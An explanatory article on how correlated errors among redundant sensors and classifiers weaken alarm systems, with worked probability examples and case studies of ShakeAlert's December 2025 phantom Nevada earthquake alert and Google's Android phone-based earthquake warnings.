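# Correlated errors in AI classifiers that combine many sensors, and what they do to alarm systems

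## How errors that occur together change an alarm system

An alarm system monitors for a rare event that is dangerous to miss, such as an earthquake, a cardiac arrest, a gunshot or a missile launch, and warns someone when the event seems to be happening. Many such systems now pass readings from several sensors or data streams to a classifier, a program that assigns an input to a category such as "earthquake" or "no earthquake". Engineers add redundant sensors and classifiers so that one failure does not decide the outcome, but the extra components give less protection if they tend to fail at the same time. Two detectors that are each wrong once in a hundred cases will both be wrong once in ten thousand cases if their errors are unrelated. They can both be wrong far more often if their errors are correlated, meaning that the detectors tend to be wrong on the same inputs.

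Alarm systems all work in much the same way. Sensors turn ground motion, blood pressure or sound into a stream of numbers. A classifier converts the latest time window of that stream, perhaps a second or a minute long, into a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm, and a person or a machine responds. Programmers wrote the rules of some classifiers by hand, but a learned classifier gets its rule from training data, which consists of past examples labeled with their correct categories.

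A false alarm is an alarm raised when no event happened, and a miss is an event that raised no alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Medical statisticians, who have worked on combining imperfect tests for decades, use the complements of these two errors. Sensitivity is the share of real events that a test detects, and specificity is the share of non-events that it correctly identifies as negative.

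Some alarm systems use automated alerting, in which the system sends the alarm or acts on it without a person confirming it. Others use a human-in-the-loop check, which requires that confirmation first. The person checking acts as a second detector, whose false alarms and misses can correlate with the machine's. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing other evidence, leads the person to repeat the machine's mistakes. Alert fatigue, a slower or weaker response to alarms after many false or unhelpful ones, leads the person to neglect real events.

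### Three designs of sensor fusion

Sensor fusion means combining several sensors or data streams into one judgement. In the simplest design, a single model receives all the data and outputs one score. The model can use patterns that no single sensor shows, such as a tremor that reaches one station and then the next a few seconds later. But this design offers no protection against a mistake in the model itself, however many sensors it uses.

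Designers can instead give each sensor its own model and combine the decisions. *Distributed Detection of a Non-cooperative Target via Generalized Locally-optimum Approaches* (2016) analyses an arrangement in which each sensor sends its decision to a fusion centre, which applies a threshold chosen to hold the whole network to a certain false-alarm rate. A voting rule sets how many detectors must agree to raise an alarm, which can be one, all, or k out of n. A fusion centre can also weight the votes. *Distributed Detection Fusion via Monte Carlo Importance Sampling* (2016) recounts how Chair and Varshney derived the best rule for a given set of detectors from the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observed pattern of votes is with the event than without it. If the detectors err independently, this ratio is a product of one factor per detector, and the designer needs only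 each detector's own error rates. According to *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas* (2018), earlier optimal rules for correlated yes-or-no decisions also require prior information about how the sensors behave jointly, which a single sensor's data sheet does not provide.

A third possibility is an ensemble, in which several models receive all the data and the system combines their outputs into one. This protects against flaws peculiar to one model. It doesn't protect against a broken sensor, because every model receives the same bad data, and it helps little with flaws that the models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 language models and took the majority answer. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the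 models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option.

### Why the true state has to stay fixed

Good detectors agree most of the time because they respond to the same event, so counting how often they agree reveals little about their mistakes. For example, suppose two detectors each raise an alarm in 99% of windows with an earthquake and in 1% of windows without one, and their errors are independent. On a test set in which half the windows contain an earthquake, the correlation between their outputs is 0.96. In the field, with one earthquake per 100,000 windows, it is about 0.001. Because the errors are independent, both correlations come only from the detectors' responses to earthquakes, which are much rarer in the field.

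An analyst can correct for this by holding the true state of the world fixed, checking whether false alarms coincide in windows without an event and, separately, whether misses coincide in windows with one. Statisticians call any association that remains within either group conditional dependence. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when this dependence is positive, the second test detects a larger share of the sick people whom the first test caught than of those it missed.

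The correlation between classifiers' false alarms can differ from the correlation between their misses. *Comparison of Two Bayesian Methods*, which deals with diagnostic tests, therefore defines one correlation for people with the disease and another for people without it. Machine learning researchers often use a single pooled figure instead. For example, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, score each classification 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then correlate two models' scores across the inputs. Almost every input to an alarm system is a window in which nothing happens, so a pooled figure from the field describes the false alarms and gives almost no information about the misses.

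### Two detectors wrong at once

Consider a window without an event. Let A equal 1 if the first detector raises a false alarm and 0 if it does not, let B stand for the second detector in the same way, and let both have the false-alarm rate p. The covariance of A and B is the chance that both equal 1, minus the chance that independence would give: P(both) − p². A quantity that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has the variance p(1 − p). The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by this variance, which both detectors share:

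ρ = (P(both) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Solving for the chance of a joint false alarm gives

P(both) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0, the two detectors raise a false alarm together in 0.0001 of the windows. With ρ = 0.1, a weak correlation in many settings, they do so in 0.00109 of the windows, about eleven times as often.

Writing the same formula as (1 − ρ)p² + ρp helps explain the jump. The pair behaves as though the two detectors were a single detector in a fraction ρ of the windows and independent in the rest. When errors are rare, p² is so small that the shared term, ρp, is the larger one once ρ exceeds about p. Correlation also limits the benefit of improving each detector. Cutting each detector's false-alarm rate from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the joint rate a hundredfold if the errors are independent, but only about elevenfold, to about 0.0001, if ρ = 0.1.

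The same correlation therefore increases joint errors more for accurate detectors, relative to the number expected if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three language models from different companies as judges of which of two answers was better. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Detectors that err 1% of the time exceed that multiple at a correlation of 0.1.

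Negative correlation between two detectors' errors can help only slightly when false alarms are rare. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, note that the error rates of two tests limit how their results can covary. For two detectors with p = 0.01, the joint rate cannot fall below zero, so ρ cannot fall below about −0.01. Even if their false alarms never coincided, the pair would average only one fewer joint false alarm per ten thousand windows than an independent pair.

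What these rates mean for the people who receive the alarms depends on the base rate, which is how often the event really occurs among the cases examined. The quantity that matters to them is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, define it by a formula that amounts to

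positive predictive value = f × s / (f × s + (1 − f) × a),

where f is the base rate, s the sensitivity and a the false-alarm rate of the whole system. When f is low, as they point out, false positives are the main source of error.

Suppose one window in 100,000 contains a true event, and each detector has a sensitivity of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. A single detector raises about 1,000 false alarms for each true one, so roughly 0.1% of its alarms are true. If the system raises an alarm only when two detectors both detect an event, and their errors are independent, about 10 false alarms remain per 100,000 windows and about 9% of alarms are true. If both false alarms and misses have a correlation of 0.1, about 109 false alarms remain and about 0.9% of alarms are true. If each window lasts one minute, 100,000 windows span about 69 days. The single detector then produces about 14 false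 alarms a day, the independent pair about one a week, and the correlated pair about three every two days.

The second detector in that example is still worth having because it removes nine out of ten false alarms, but it is worth much less than a designer who assumed independence would have expected. The first alarm multiplies the odds of a real event by its likelihood ratio, 99. An independent second alarm would multiply them by 99 again, but a second alarm with ρ = 0.1 multiplies them by about 9.

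Designers assume independence, often because they have no better option. Böttcher and colleagues, who mostly make the assumption themselves, say it is common in medicine because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers typically do not report how their tests depend on one another. Fanshawe and colleagues add that the correlation is unavailable when each test was studied separately, in different patients. In that case, they advise trying a range of plausible correlations to see how much the result changes.

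### How the voting rule decides the direction

Correlated false alarms can raise or lower a system's false alarm rate, depending on how it combines its detectors. If all detectors must agree, the system raises a false alarm only when every detector errs at once, and correlation makes that more likely. If any one detector can trigger the alarm, the system raises a false alarm whenever at least one errs. For two detectors, the chance of this in a given window is 2p − P(both), which falls as their false alarms overlap more. In the running example, it falls slightly, from 0.0199 to 0.0189.

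For misses the pattern is reversed. A system in which any one detector suffices overlooks an event only if both detectors miss it, so correlated misses hurt. A system in which both must agree overlooks an event if either detector misses it, and here overlap helps a little. With a miss rate of 1% for each detector, the numbers are the same as for false alarms and change places:

| Two detectors, each wrong 1% of the time | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 |
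|---|---|---|
| Both must agree: false-alarm rate | 0.0001 | 0.00109 |
| Both must agree: miss rate | 0.0199 | 0.0189 |
| Any one suffices: false-alarm rate | 0.0199 | 0.0189 |
| Any one suffices: miss rate | 0.0001 | 0.00109 |

The harm and the benefit are the same absolute size, 0.00099 in each case. The harm is much larger in proportion, because it increases the error that the voting rule was meant to suppress. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, gives the same result in general form. Its formulas for each rule include one covariance term for sick animals and one for healthy animals.

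In a study by Fanshawe and colleagues, 1,309 Oxford patients with symptoms each took two stool tests for hidden blood, which can be a sign of colorectal cancer. Of the 1,299 who did not have cancer, 129 tested positive on the first test and 111 on the second. If the errors had been independent, about 11 of these people would have tested positive both times, but 63 did, a correlation of 0.479. Requiring both tests to be positive would therefore have sent 63 people without cancer for further investigation instead of the expected 11. Requiring at least one positive test would have sent 177 instead of 229. Among the ten patients with cancer, the first test missed one case, and the second test missed it too. With so few cases, the estimated correlation of 0.667 for patients with cancer is very uncertain.

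The Oxford patients took the same test twice, so one would expect the results to be highly correlated. The example is useful because a designer could easily have assumed independence, and so overestimated both the value of a confirming test and the number of false positives added by a second chance to test positive.

Rules between the extremes, such as a majority vote, behave less simply. Böttcher and colleagues find that a majority vote of three independent tests has both a higher sensitivity and a lower false-alarm rate than a single test of the same quality. With p = 0.01, two or more of three independent detectors raise a false alarm together in 0.0003 of the windows. If each pair of detectors has a correlation of 0.1, this rate can range from 0.0011, when coinciding false alarms always involve all three detectors, to 0.0033, when they involve only two at a time and so spread over more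 windows. The pairwise correlation alone doesn't determine where in this range the rate falls. Hossain and colleagues found a related problem with their language-model judges. When errors were concentrated in a smaller group of judges, the average correlation could go down while the majority's decisions became less reliable.

### The effective number of detectors

For larger groups there is a convenient summary of what correlation takes away. If n detectors each have the error rate p and every pair has the correlation ρ, the share of detectors that err on a given input has a variance of p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ), as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. Independent detectors would have p(1 − p)/n. Asking how many independent detectors would give the same variance yields the effective number:

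effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten detectors with ρ = 0.3 have an effective number of 2.7. A hundred have 3.3, and adding more brings almost no benefit because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. In an example from *Odds Law* (2026), a committee of a thousand members whose votes have a correlation of 0.1 produces a combined vote no steadier than that of about ten independent voters.

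*Hidden Clones* (2026) credits the formula to Kish (1965) and applies it to ensembles that contain several close relatives of one model. A large family of nearly identical models amounts to about one independent vote, but a simple count gives every member a vote, so the family can outvote better models from smaller families. This is the practical reason for diversity, meaning differences between redundant components that are intended to make their errors differ. Beyond the first few detectors, lowering ρ increases the effective number more than raising n does.

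The effective number can understate how much correlation harms an alarm that requires agreement. Two detectors with ρ = 0.1 have an effective number of 1.8, close to the 2 of independent detectors, but the same correlation multiplied their joint false alarms by eleven. The formula concerns the variance of an average, whereas an alarm that requires agreement depends on the rare occasions when all the detectors are wrong at once. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.21 and an effective number of about 3.5 in their main group of ten judges, and they warn that this number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. When they mixed six strong commercial judges with five weaker open ones, the effective number was 3.8, and the majority was right 91.5% of the time. Three of the strong judges alone had an effective number of only 1.4, but their majority was right more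 often, 93.3% of the time.

A better rule for combining the votes does not remove the limit either. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) shows that even with unlimited models and the best possible rule, some error remains as long as the models share a common source of difficulty. By the paper's formula, models that are each right 80% of the time and have a correlation of 0.3 leave an error rate of about 6%. That 0.3 is the correlation between hidden continuous variables behind the errors, rather than between the errors themselves, so it cannot be used in the formula for joint false alarms.

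### The same system at many sites

Errors can also be correlated across separate installations. Suppose that 24 sites run the same alarm software, each with its own sensors and alarms. No vote combines the sites' outputs, so a shared weakness does not raise the false-alarm rate at any site above the software's own rate. Correlation changes when the false alarms arrive but not their average total, which is 24 times the average at one site, because averages add up even when the quantities depend on one another.

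If the N sites are independent, the total number of false alarms in a window has variance Np(1 − p). Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, a factor that *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces to Boland and Ladha, who studied correlated votes around 1990. For 24 sites with ρ = 0.2 the factor is 5.6, so the typical deviation from the average (the square root of the variance) is 2.4 times as large.

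If each of the 24 sites has a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, the average is 0.24 false alarms per window over all sites. If the sites are also independent, 79% of windows pass without a false alarm, and three or more sites raise one together about once in 600 windows. The crudest way to produce the correlation of 0.2 is for all sites to behave as one in a fifth of the windows and independently in the rest. The average is then still 0.24, and the share of windows without a false alarm rises to 83%, but about once in 500 windows all 24 sites raise a false alarm together. Real common causes rarely reach every site, so real bursts would usually be smaller and more frequent.

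When false alarms at different sites occur together, a central team that answers alarms from all the sites and is staffed for the average number will be idle more often than planned and then overwhelmed. The people at any one site have no way of noticing the pattern, because their own log shows the usual number of false alarms at seemingly random times. Someone has to compare the times in the logs of several sites to find it.

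### Where the correlation comes from

A common cause is one fault or condition that makes several components fail at once. The nuclear industry has systematically recorded such failures because a reactor depends on backup pumps, valves and generators that must not all fail together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed 15 years of reports from power plants. *Resolution of Generic Issue 145, Actions to Reduce Common-Cause Failures* (NRC, 1999) uses the term "coupling factor" for whatever makes a group of components susceptible to the same cause, such as similar hardware, maintenance, environment or operation. For emergency diesel generators, the data included 131 common-cause events, counting partial ones, and 1,346 independent failures.

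The most tangible coupling in alarm systems is shared hardware or a shared link. Sensors that look separate on a diagram may share a power supply, clock, amplifier or network connection, and a fault there corrupts all their readings at once. Identical sensors can also have the same factory defect or calibration mistake. In one of the NRC's examples, a calibration procedure contained an incorrect setting, which technicians then applied to several relief valves.

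A shared environment can correlate errors even when every component works as designed. Suppose that storms fill a tenth of all time windows, and that each of two sensors has a false-alarm rate of 9.1% during storms and 0.1% otherwise, which averages 1%. Even if the sensors' false alarms are independent within storms and within calm weather, over the whole year they have a correlation of about 0.07 and coincide about eight times as often as they would if they were independent year-round. Engineers who test the pair only in calm weather will not find this correlation.

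Shared training data or a shared design has a similar effect inside the classifiers. Li and colleagues distinguish models of different types trained on the same dataset, models of one type with overlapping input variables, and models adapted from the same large pre-trained model. Programs from separate companies can also fail together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) offers overlapping training data as one possible explanation for the similar forecasting errors of three companies' language models. A shared weakness may stay hidden until a distribution shift, when the inputs no longer resemble the training data. Control software that doesn't use machine learning has the same problem. If backup channels run identical code, any defect in that code is present in every channel. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) gives guidance on common-cause failures from latent design defects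 in digital control systems.

A shared software update can correlate errors that had little correlation before. Sites that ran different versions, with different quirks, all run the same version after the update, so the previous year's record of independent errors no longer describes them. The closest evidence in the NRC's review concerns changes to physical plant rather than software. Many of the common-cause failures that came from design problems followed a design change, which the NRC attributed to insufficiently rigorous review. The NRC also found that staff discovered most common-cause problems when a routine check of one component turned up a defect and they then found it in the backup too. That gives some reason to update a few sites first and watch them, since updating every site at once leaves no unchanged site for comparison.

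An adversary who finds an input that fools one detector can use it against every detector with the same weakness, and can choose the most damaging time to do so.

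## Earthquake warnings for earthquakes that did not happen

An earthquake's two main kinds of wave are P waves, which do little damage, and S waves, which travel at roughly half the speed and cause most of the shaking. An earthquake early warning system detects the P waves near the source and sends an alert over phone networks. The alert travels far faster than the S waves, so people close to the source may get a few seconds of warning, and people far away more than a minute. To give them that time, the system must decide whether an earthquake has begun when the waves have reached only a few sensors, so a few simultaneous faulty readings can cause a false alarm.

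The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs ShakeAlert, the earthquake early warning system for the US West Coast. On 4 December 2025, the system sent an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. Phones sounded as far away as San Francisco, some 200 miles from the reported location.

### From station triggers to a phone alert

ShakeAlert has nearly 1,700 stations in California, Oregon and Washington, according to the New York Times report *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025). It also uses data from neighbouring states such as Nevada, because people in California can feel earthquakes that happen there.

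Each station measures ground motion with a seismometer and streams the readings to processing centres. When the motion at a station suddenly rises well above its usual level, the software registers a trigger. A passing lorry can cause a single trigger, so the software searches for a place and time of origin that would explain when the wave reached each triggered station. It also estimates the magnitude, which describes the earthquake at its source, from the first movements. It then uses these estimates to predict the intensity, which is the strength of shaking at a particular place.

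MyShake, an app from the University of California, Berkeley, sends alerts for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more. ShakeAlert (2025), the automatic report on the false event, states that the government's Wireless Emergency Alerts require an estimated magnitude of at least 5.0 and go only to places with a predicted intensity of at least 4, which means light shaking.

ShakeAlert's estimates come from three algorithms. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) examines how they handled a real earthquake of magnitude 7.0 off Cape Mendocino, California, in December 2024. EPIC, which treats an earthquake as a single point, produced the first solution 15 seconds after the earthquake began, with a magnitude of 5.6 and a location about 10 km off. FinDer, which estimates how far the rupture extends along a fault, followed three seconds later. GFAST-PGD,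 which uses satellite positioning to measure how far the ground has moved, did not reach its threshold for an alert. Seismologists wrote the procedures for all three, using thresholds, templates and formulas fitted to past earthquakes, so the core of ShakeAlert is a set of rules rather than a learned classifier.

EPIC and FinDer both depend on the seismic stations, so bad readings can reach both. Lux and colleagues found a false trigger in the Cape Mendocino data. It happened to keep the estimated location accurate, but they list the handling of such triggers among the problems the earthquake exposed.

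The paper *Earthquake Detection in a Static and Dynamic Environment* describes MyShake as a project that combines a seismic method with machine learning on volunteers' phones. Each phone's classifier was a small neural network that learned from examples to tell earthquake shaking from everyday movement. The classifier had no part in the false alarm of December 2025. Officials explained in KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by 'Something Out in the Field'* that the app only passed on an alert that ShakeAlert had generated from its stations.

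### Five stations, three faults

The first message went out at 8:07 a.m. Pacific time. It was based on data from five stations and gave a magnitude of 5.9, which the software never revised. It predicted moderate shaking in Carson City after about 7 seconds, and light shaking in Reno after 12 seconds and in South Lake Tahoe after 15.

The alert reached the public through Wireless Emergency Alerts, MyShake and phone operating systems. Receiving it through two of these services gave no more evidence of an earthquake than receiving it through one, because they all passed on the same decision. At least one television station, KTVU, then reported the earthquake.

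USGS soon cancelled the alert. "There was no M5.9 earthquake near Carson City, NV," it wrote in a post that 2 News Nevada (2025) reproduced. That day, officials told KQED that at least four stations had detected ground motion and that they did not yet know what had caused the shaking. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, said something may have happened "out in the field". Because several stations agreed, the experts also looked for a real disturbance, even though they already knew it was not an earthquake.

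A week later, the explanation had changed from a cause in the ground to a problem with the equipment. Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, told Graff that a faulty power system at one Nevada station had played a role. Angie Lux of the Berkeley Seismology Lab said that the malfunctioning station had disrupted data transmission, and that ShakeAlert should have discarded the bad data but did not.

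USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), which the agency published on 13 January, describes three separate faults:

- Three of the five stations gave false readings because communications between Reno and the ShakeAlert processing centres malfunctioned.
- The fourth station had a malfunctioning seismometer.
- The fifth stood in a built-up area and triggered on local noise. Such triggers are common at urban stations, but they are rarely strong enough to cause concern.

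The statement doesn't mention the power failure, which may have disrupted the communications. It says that the processing software's controls against signals of this kind "proved insufficient" and that USGS is changing how the software recognises and processes false triggers, but it doesn't identify the safeguard that failed. In a December letter, five members of Congress had asked why several stations would report shaking that never occurred and what checks ShakeAlert applies before it alerts the public (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). USGS called its January analysis preliminary and does not seem to have published a final one.

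On the evening of 23 March 2026, the USGS automated detection system listed more false earthquakes in northern California. *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (SFist, 2026) reports magnitudes of 3.2 to 3.8 at sites from the Oregon border region to the Sierra Nevada, two of them offshore. These magnitudes were well below the level at which MyShake sounds, and no phone alarms went off. Several false detections in distant places on one evening suggest a common cause, but USGS has apparently not said what it was.

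### What a shared link does to the odds

Five agreeing stations look like overwhelming evidence, and a simple calculation with invented numbers shows why they were not. Suppose that each station has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false trigger in a given time window. If the stations err independently, the chance that all five trigger falsely in the same window is

(10⁻³)⁵ = 10⁻¹⁵.

Now suppose that three of them share a communications link, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a way that makes all three trigger. The false alarm then needs only one link failure and two separate false triggers, and its chance is

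10⁻⁴ × (10⁻³)² = 10⁻¹⁰.

That is 100,000 times as likely, even though the link fails less often than any single station does. When the link fails, the three stations count as one detector, so the five amount to three independent detectors.

If each window lasts one minute, a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ means one false alarm in 1.9 billion years, and 10⁻¹⁰ means one in 19,000 years. These figures are for one group of five stations. In a network with 300 such groups, shared links would cause a false alarm about every 63 years. If one station in each group is in a noisy city and triggers falsely once in 100 windows instead of once in 1,000, the interval falls to about six years.

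A broken sensor raises the risk further because it can keep triggering falsely until a technician repairs it. Suppose the fourth station's seismometer has a fault that makes it trigger in one window in ten. Together with the noisy city station and the shared link, this makes the chance of a false alert 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ per window, a thousand times the earlier figure. The faulty station cannot cause an alert alone, but whenever it triggers, the group is one vote closer to a false alarm. Repairing or disconnecting a station that triggers too often therefore protects the system even if that station has never caused an alert.

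Requiring more stations does not help if the added stations share the link. If the rule required seven stations and five of them shared the link, the chance would still be 10⁻¹⁰, because the same failure would produce the two additional votes. It would be better to count all the stations on one link as a single vote. On 4 December, that rule would have counted three votes rather than five.

Nobody outside the agency knows the true rates. Most link failures interrupt the data, which can cause a missed earthquake but not a false alarm. The dangerous failures deliver corrupted readings that resemble ground motion. They must be rare, because ShakeAlert had sent more than 170 real alerts since 2019 before its first entirely false one. Counted by event, more than 99% of its alerts were true.

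### The same detector on millions of phones

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts uses a vast number of poor sensors, the accelerometers that phones use to rotate their screens, whereas ShakeAlert relies on a modest number of good instruments. Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026) describe how Google's system works in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*. A phone takes part while it is plugged in and lying still. If its acceleration changes suddenly in a way that suggests a P or S wave, it sends the readings and an approximate location to a server. The server compares the pattern of triggered phones with the pattern that an earthquake at each possible place and time would produce. It declares an earthquake once one candidate explains the data with enough confidence.

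Google's system pools readings from many phones, so no single phone needs to be reliable. People bump tables and slam doors all the time, but not in hundreds of homes in the order in which a seismic wave would arrive. Pooling allowed Google to offer warnings in countries without their own seismic network. Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2025) report in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* that over three years the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month and sent alerts for about 60 of them, those of magnitude 4.5 or more, in 98 countries.

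According to Live Science's *Google has turned 2 billion smartphones into a global earthquake warning system*, the system had issued alerts for 1,279 events by March 2024, and three were false. That is a positive predictive value of 99.8%, again counted by event rather than by the number of people alerted.

Thunderstorms caused two of the three false warnings. Heavy thunder shakes phones over a wide area, and the vibrations spread outwards from a centre, as they do in an earthquake. A mass notification from an unrelated system caused the third by making many phones vibrate at once. Each false warning had a single cause that affected many phones, rather than separate disturbances that happened to coincide. Additional phones would have been shaken by the same thunder or received the same notification.

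Better modelling can help, because sound travels through air much more slowly than seismic waves through rock. *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* reports that the thunderstorms led Google's team to improve its models of acoustic events. Such fixes deal with causes engineers already know about. In February 2025, after the period covered by that count, Android phones in Brazil received alerts for an offshore earthquake that had not happened. Google apologised and suspended the alerts there.

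### Real shaking from the wrong cause

The thunder and vibrating-phone cases differ from the broken link in Nevada because the phones really did shake, and the system misclassified the cause. A clearer example came in October 2024, when the Israeli army blew up an underground complex in southern Lebanon and the explosion set off earthquake alerts in northern Israel. The instruments measured the ground movement correctly, and the waves spread from a single point at the speed of seismic waves, but the alerts were false because the source was an explosion.

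Adding seismometers doesn't prevent false alarms caused by explosions. Each additional one also detects the shaking, which raises the system's mistaken confidence that an earthquake occurred. A denser network does make false alarms from faulty instruments less likely, because the readings of healthy instruments nearby won't match.

Telling explosions from earthquakes requires different information. Explosions tend to produce weak S waves compared with their P waves, so a seismologist with the full recording can often recognise one. A warning system cannot wait for that comparison because it has to send its alert before the S waves arrive. The people who planned the explosion could in principle warn the system's operators in advance, though an army may have reasons not to.

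### One magnitude estimate for everyone

Shared errors also cause missed warnings. An Android alert depends on millions of phones, but the server combines their readings into one estimate of magnitude, which determines who receives a warning. If that estimate is too low, everyone in the outer part of the danger zone goes without a warning.

Google's phone-based system greatly underestimated the magnitude 7.8 and 7.5 earthquakes that struck southern Türkiye on 6 February 2023. According to Live Science, the researchers attributed this to flaws in the system's algorithms and data collection, and have since changed both. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* reports that the Earthquake Network, a separate app that people install voluntarily, gave up to 58 seconds of warning before strong shaking in the magnitude 7.8 earthquake. The app used the same kind of sensor as Google's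 system but different software, so the phones themselves could have supported a useful warning.

The magnitude of a large earthquake is difficult to estimate because the fault is still breaking when the first alert has to go out. Magnitude is measured on a logarithmic scale, so an error of 0.5 means that the measured waves differ in size by a factor of about three. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) reports that Google reduced the typical error of its first estimate from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years.

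A magnitude 6.2 earthquake in the Sea of Marmara, near Istanbul, tested the improved system on 23 April 2025. Mousavi and colleagues, nearly all of whom work for Google, analysed how the system performed. The Turkish seismic network had two stations within 30 km of the epicentre, while 560 phones triggered in the same area. The system detected the earthquake after 5.3 seconds and eventually alerted more than 16 million users. By the paper's calculation, 90% of the people in the area of at least weak shaking lived where an alert arrived in time, with a median warning of 56 seconds. Only about 1% lived where an alert arrived but the earthquake was not felt.

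These figures describe the milder "Be Aware" alert, an ordinary notification for weak shaking. The "Take Action" alert, which fills the screen, makes a loud noise and overrides the phone's do-not-disturb setting, almost completely failed. About 8 million people experienced moderate or stronger shaking, and 99% of them were outside the area that received the louder alert. The other 1% could have received it only 7 to 18 seconds after the shaking reached them. The system's final magnitude estimate was 6.04, less than 0.2 too low, but that error made the calculated danger zone too small to cover the people on land who needed the louder alert. Most of them had already received the milder one, but Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that it would have been little use at night because it would not have woken people.

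The alert may also have impaired the sensors. An aftershock followed about two minutes after the main shock, and Turkish and European agencies put its magnitude between 4.7 and 5.9. Google's system estimated 4.13, below the threshold for an alert, and only 1,084 phones triggered. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that people were handling their phones after the first alert, although lingering waves from the main shock also blurred the signal. A phone in someone's hand is no longer still, so an alert to 16 million people can disable many sensors just when aftershocks are most likely, a problem that seismometers in the ground don't have.

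The system's hardest recent test was in Venezuela, which has no national warning system. On 24 June 2026 a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck, followed about 39 seconds later by one of magnitude 7.5. Phones detected the first within three seconds, and warnings began six seconds after that, according to The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela's quakes* (2026). The 11.4 million alerts included nearly 1.4 million "Take Action" alerts, so the system did much better at this higher alert level than it had in the Sea of Marmara.

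Its estimates still had limits. Google said that the system treated the overlapping waves as one large event. Screenshots in The Week's *Can Google predict earthquakes?* (2026) show an estimated magnitude of 6.2, but an alert shows only the estimate when it was sent, and the alerted area grew afterwards. More than 2,000 people died, and nobody knows how many the warnings saved. *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela* (Simon, 2026), a Harvard article about one of the system's developers, suggests perhaps several hundred but does not explain the figure. The Next Web said it was too soon to know whether the alerts had saved any lives.

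### Checks that fit into a few seconds

Earthquake alerts go out automatically, and people become involved only afterwards, because there is too little time for a person to check an alert first. Someone who looked at the data from 4 December for a few minutes could have seen that no earthquake was under way. But even a ten-second check would have used up all of the 7 seconds of warning predicted for Carson City and most of the 12 predicted for Reno. Strong seismic waves travel at 3 to 3.5 km per second, so a ten-second check adds 30 to 35 km to the radius around the epicentre within which a warning comes too late, and this is where the shaking is strongest.

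Designers can instead make the software wait for more stations. This also delays the warning, because the waves must first reach those stations, and the delay depends on how dense the network is. Suppose there is one station per 400 square kilometres and P waves spread at 6.4 km per second from a shallow source. They reach five stations in about 4 seconds and ten in about 5.6, so doubling the requirement adds about 1.6 seconds. With one station per 2,500 square kilometres, five stations take about 10 seconds and ten take about 14. Requiring more stations therefore adds the most delay where stations are sparse, which is also where the software has the fewest healthy stations to outvote the faulty ones.

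A real earthquake near Carson City shows the problem with waiting for data from more stations. According to ShakeAlert (2024), the automatic report on the event, ShakeAlert sent its first message 16.3 seconds after the magnitude 5.7 earthquake began on 9 December 2024. The final message, 20 seconds later, used data from 31 stations, compared with five for the phantom earthquake of 2025. That difference would make the two easy to tell apart, but waiting for 31 stations would have made the warning too late for Carson City, Reno and South Lake Tahoe, where S waves were due 2, 6 and 8 seconds after the first message.

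A magnitude 5.9 earthquake shakes every working instrument near it, so software can also count stations that record no shaking as evidence against an alert once the waves should have reached them. Mousavi and colleagues recommend exploring systems that combine phones with seismic networks, mainly to improve speed and accuracy. Combining them would also make errors less correlated. Motionless phones in Reno would have provided evidence against the five stations' data without relying on the stations' communications link, and software could use seismometers that recorded no shaking to reject a false detection from phones vibrating from a mass notification. The combination would not help with an explosion, which shakes both phones and seismometers. The two systems are not currently independent for people on the US West Coast, because Android delivers ShakeAlert's alerts there instead of its own.

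Operators can also disconnect stations they no longer trust. After the December alert, they temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations from ShakeAlert. This prevents a repeat, but until the stations return, shaking from a real earthquake in the area has to travel further before enough instruments detect it. A gentler option is to make false alarms less disruptive, as Android's separate alert levels do. An ordinary notification about weak shaking disturbs people less than a siren, so a system can send it on weaker evidence.

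As a last resort, a cancellation message can stop people from acting on the alert for longer than necessary, but it comes too late for anyone who has already dived under a table or braked hard on a motorway. A cancellation posted on social media also reaches fewer people than the alert did.

### How people respond to false alerts

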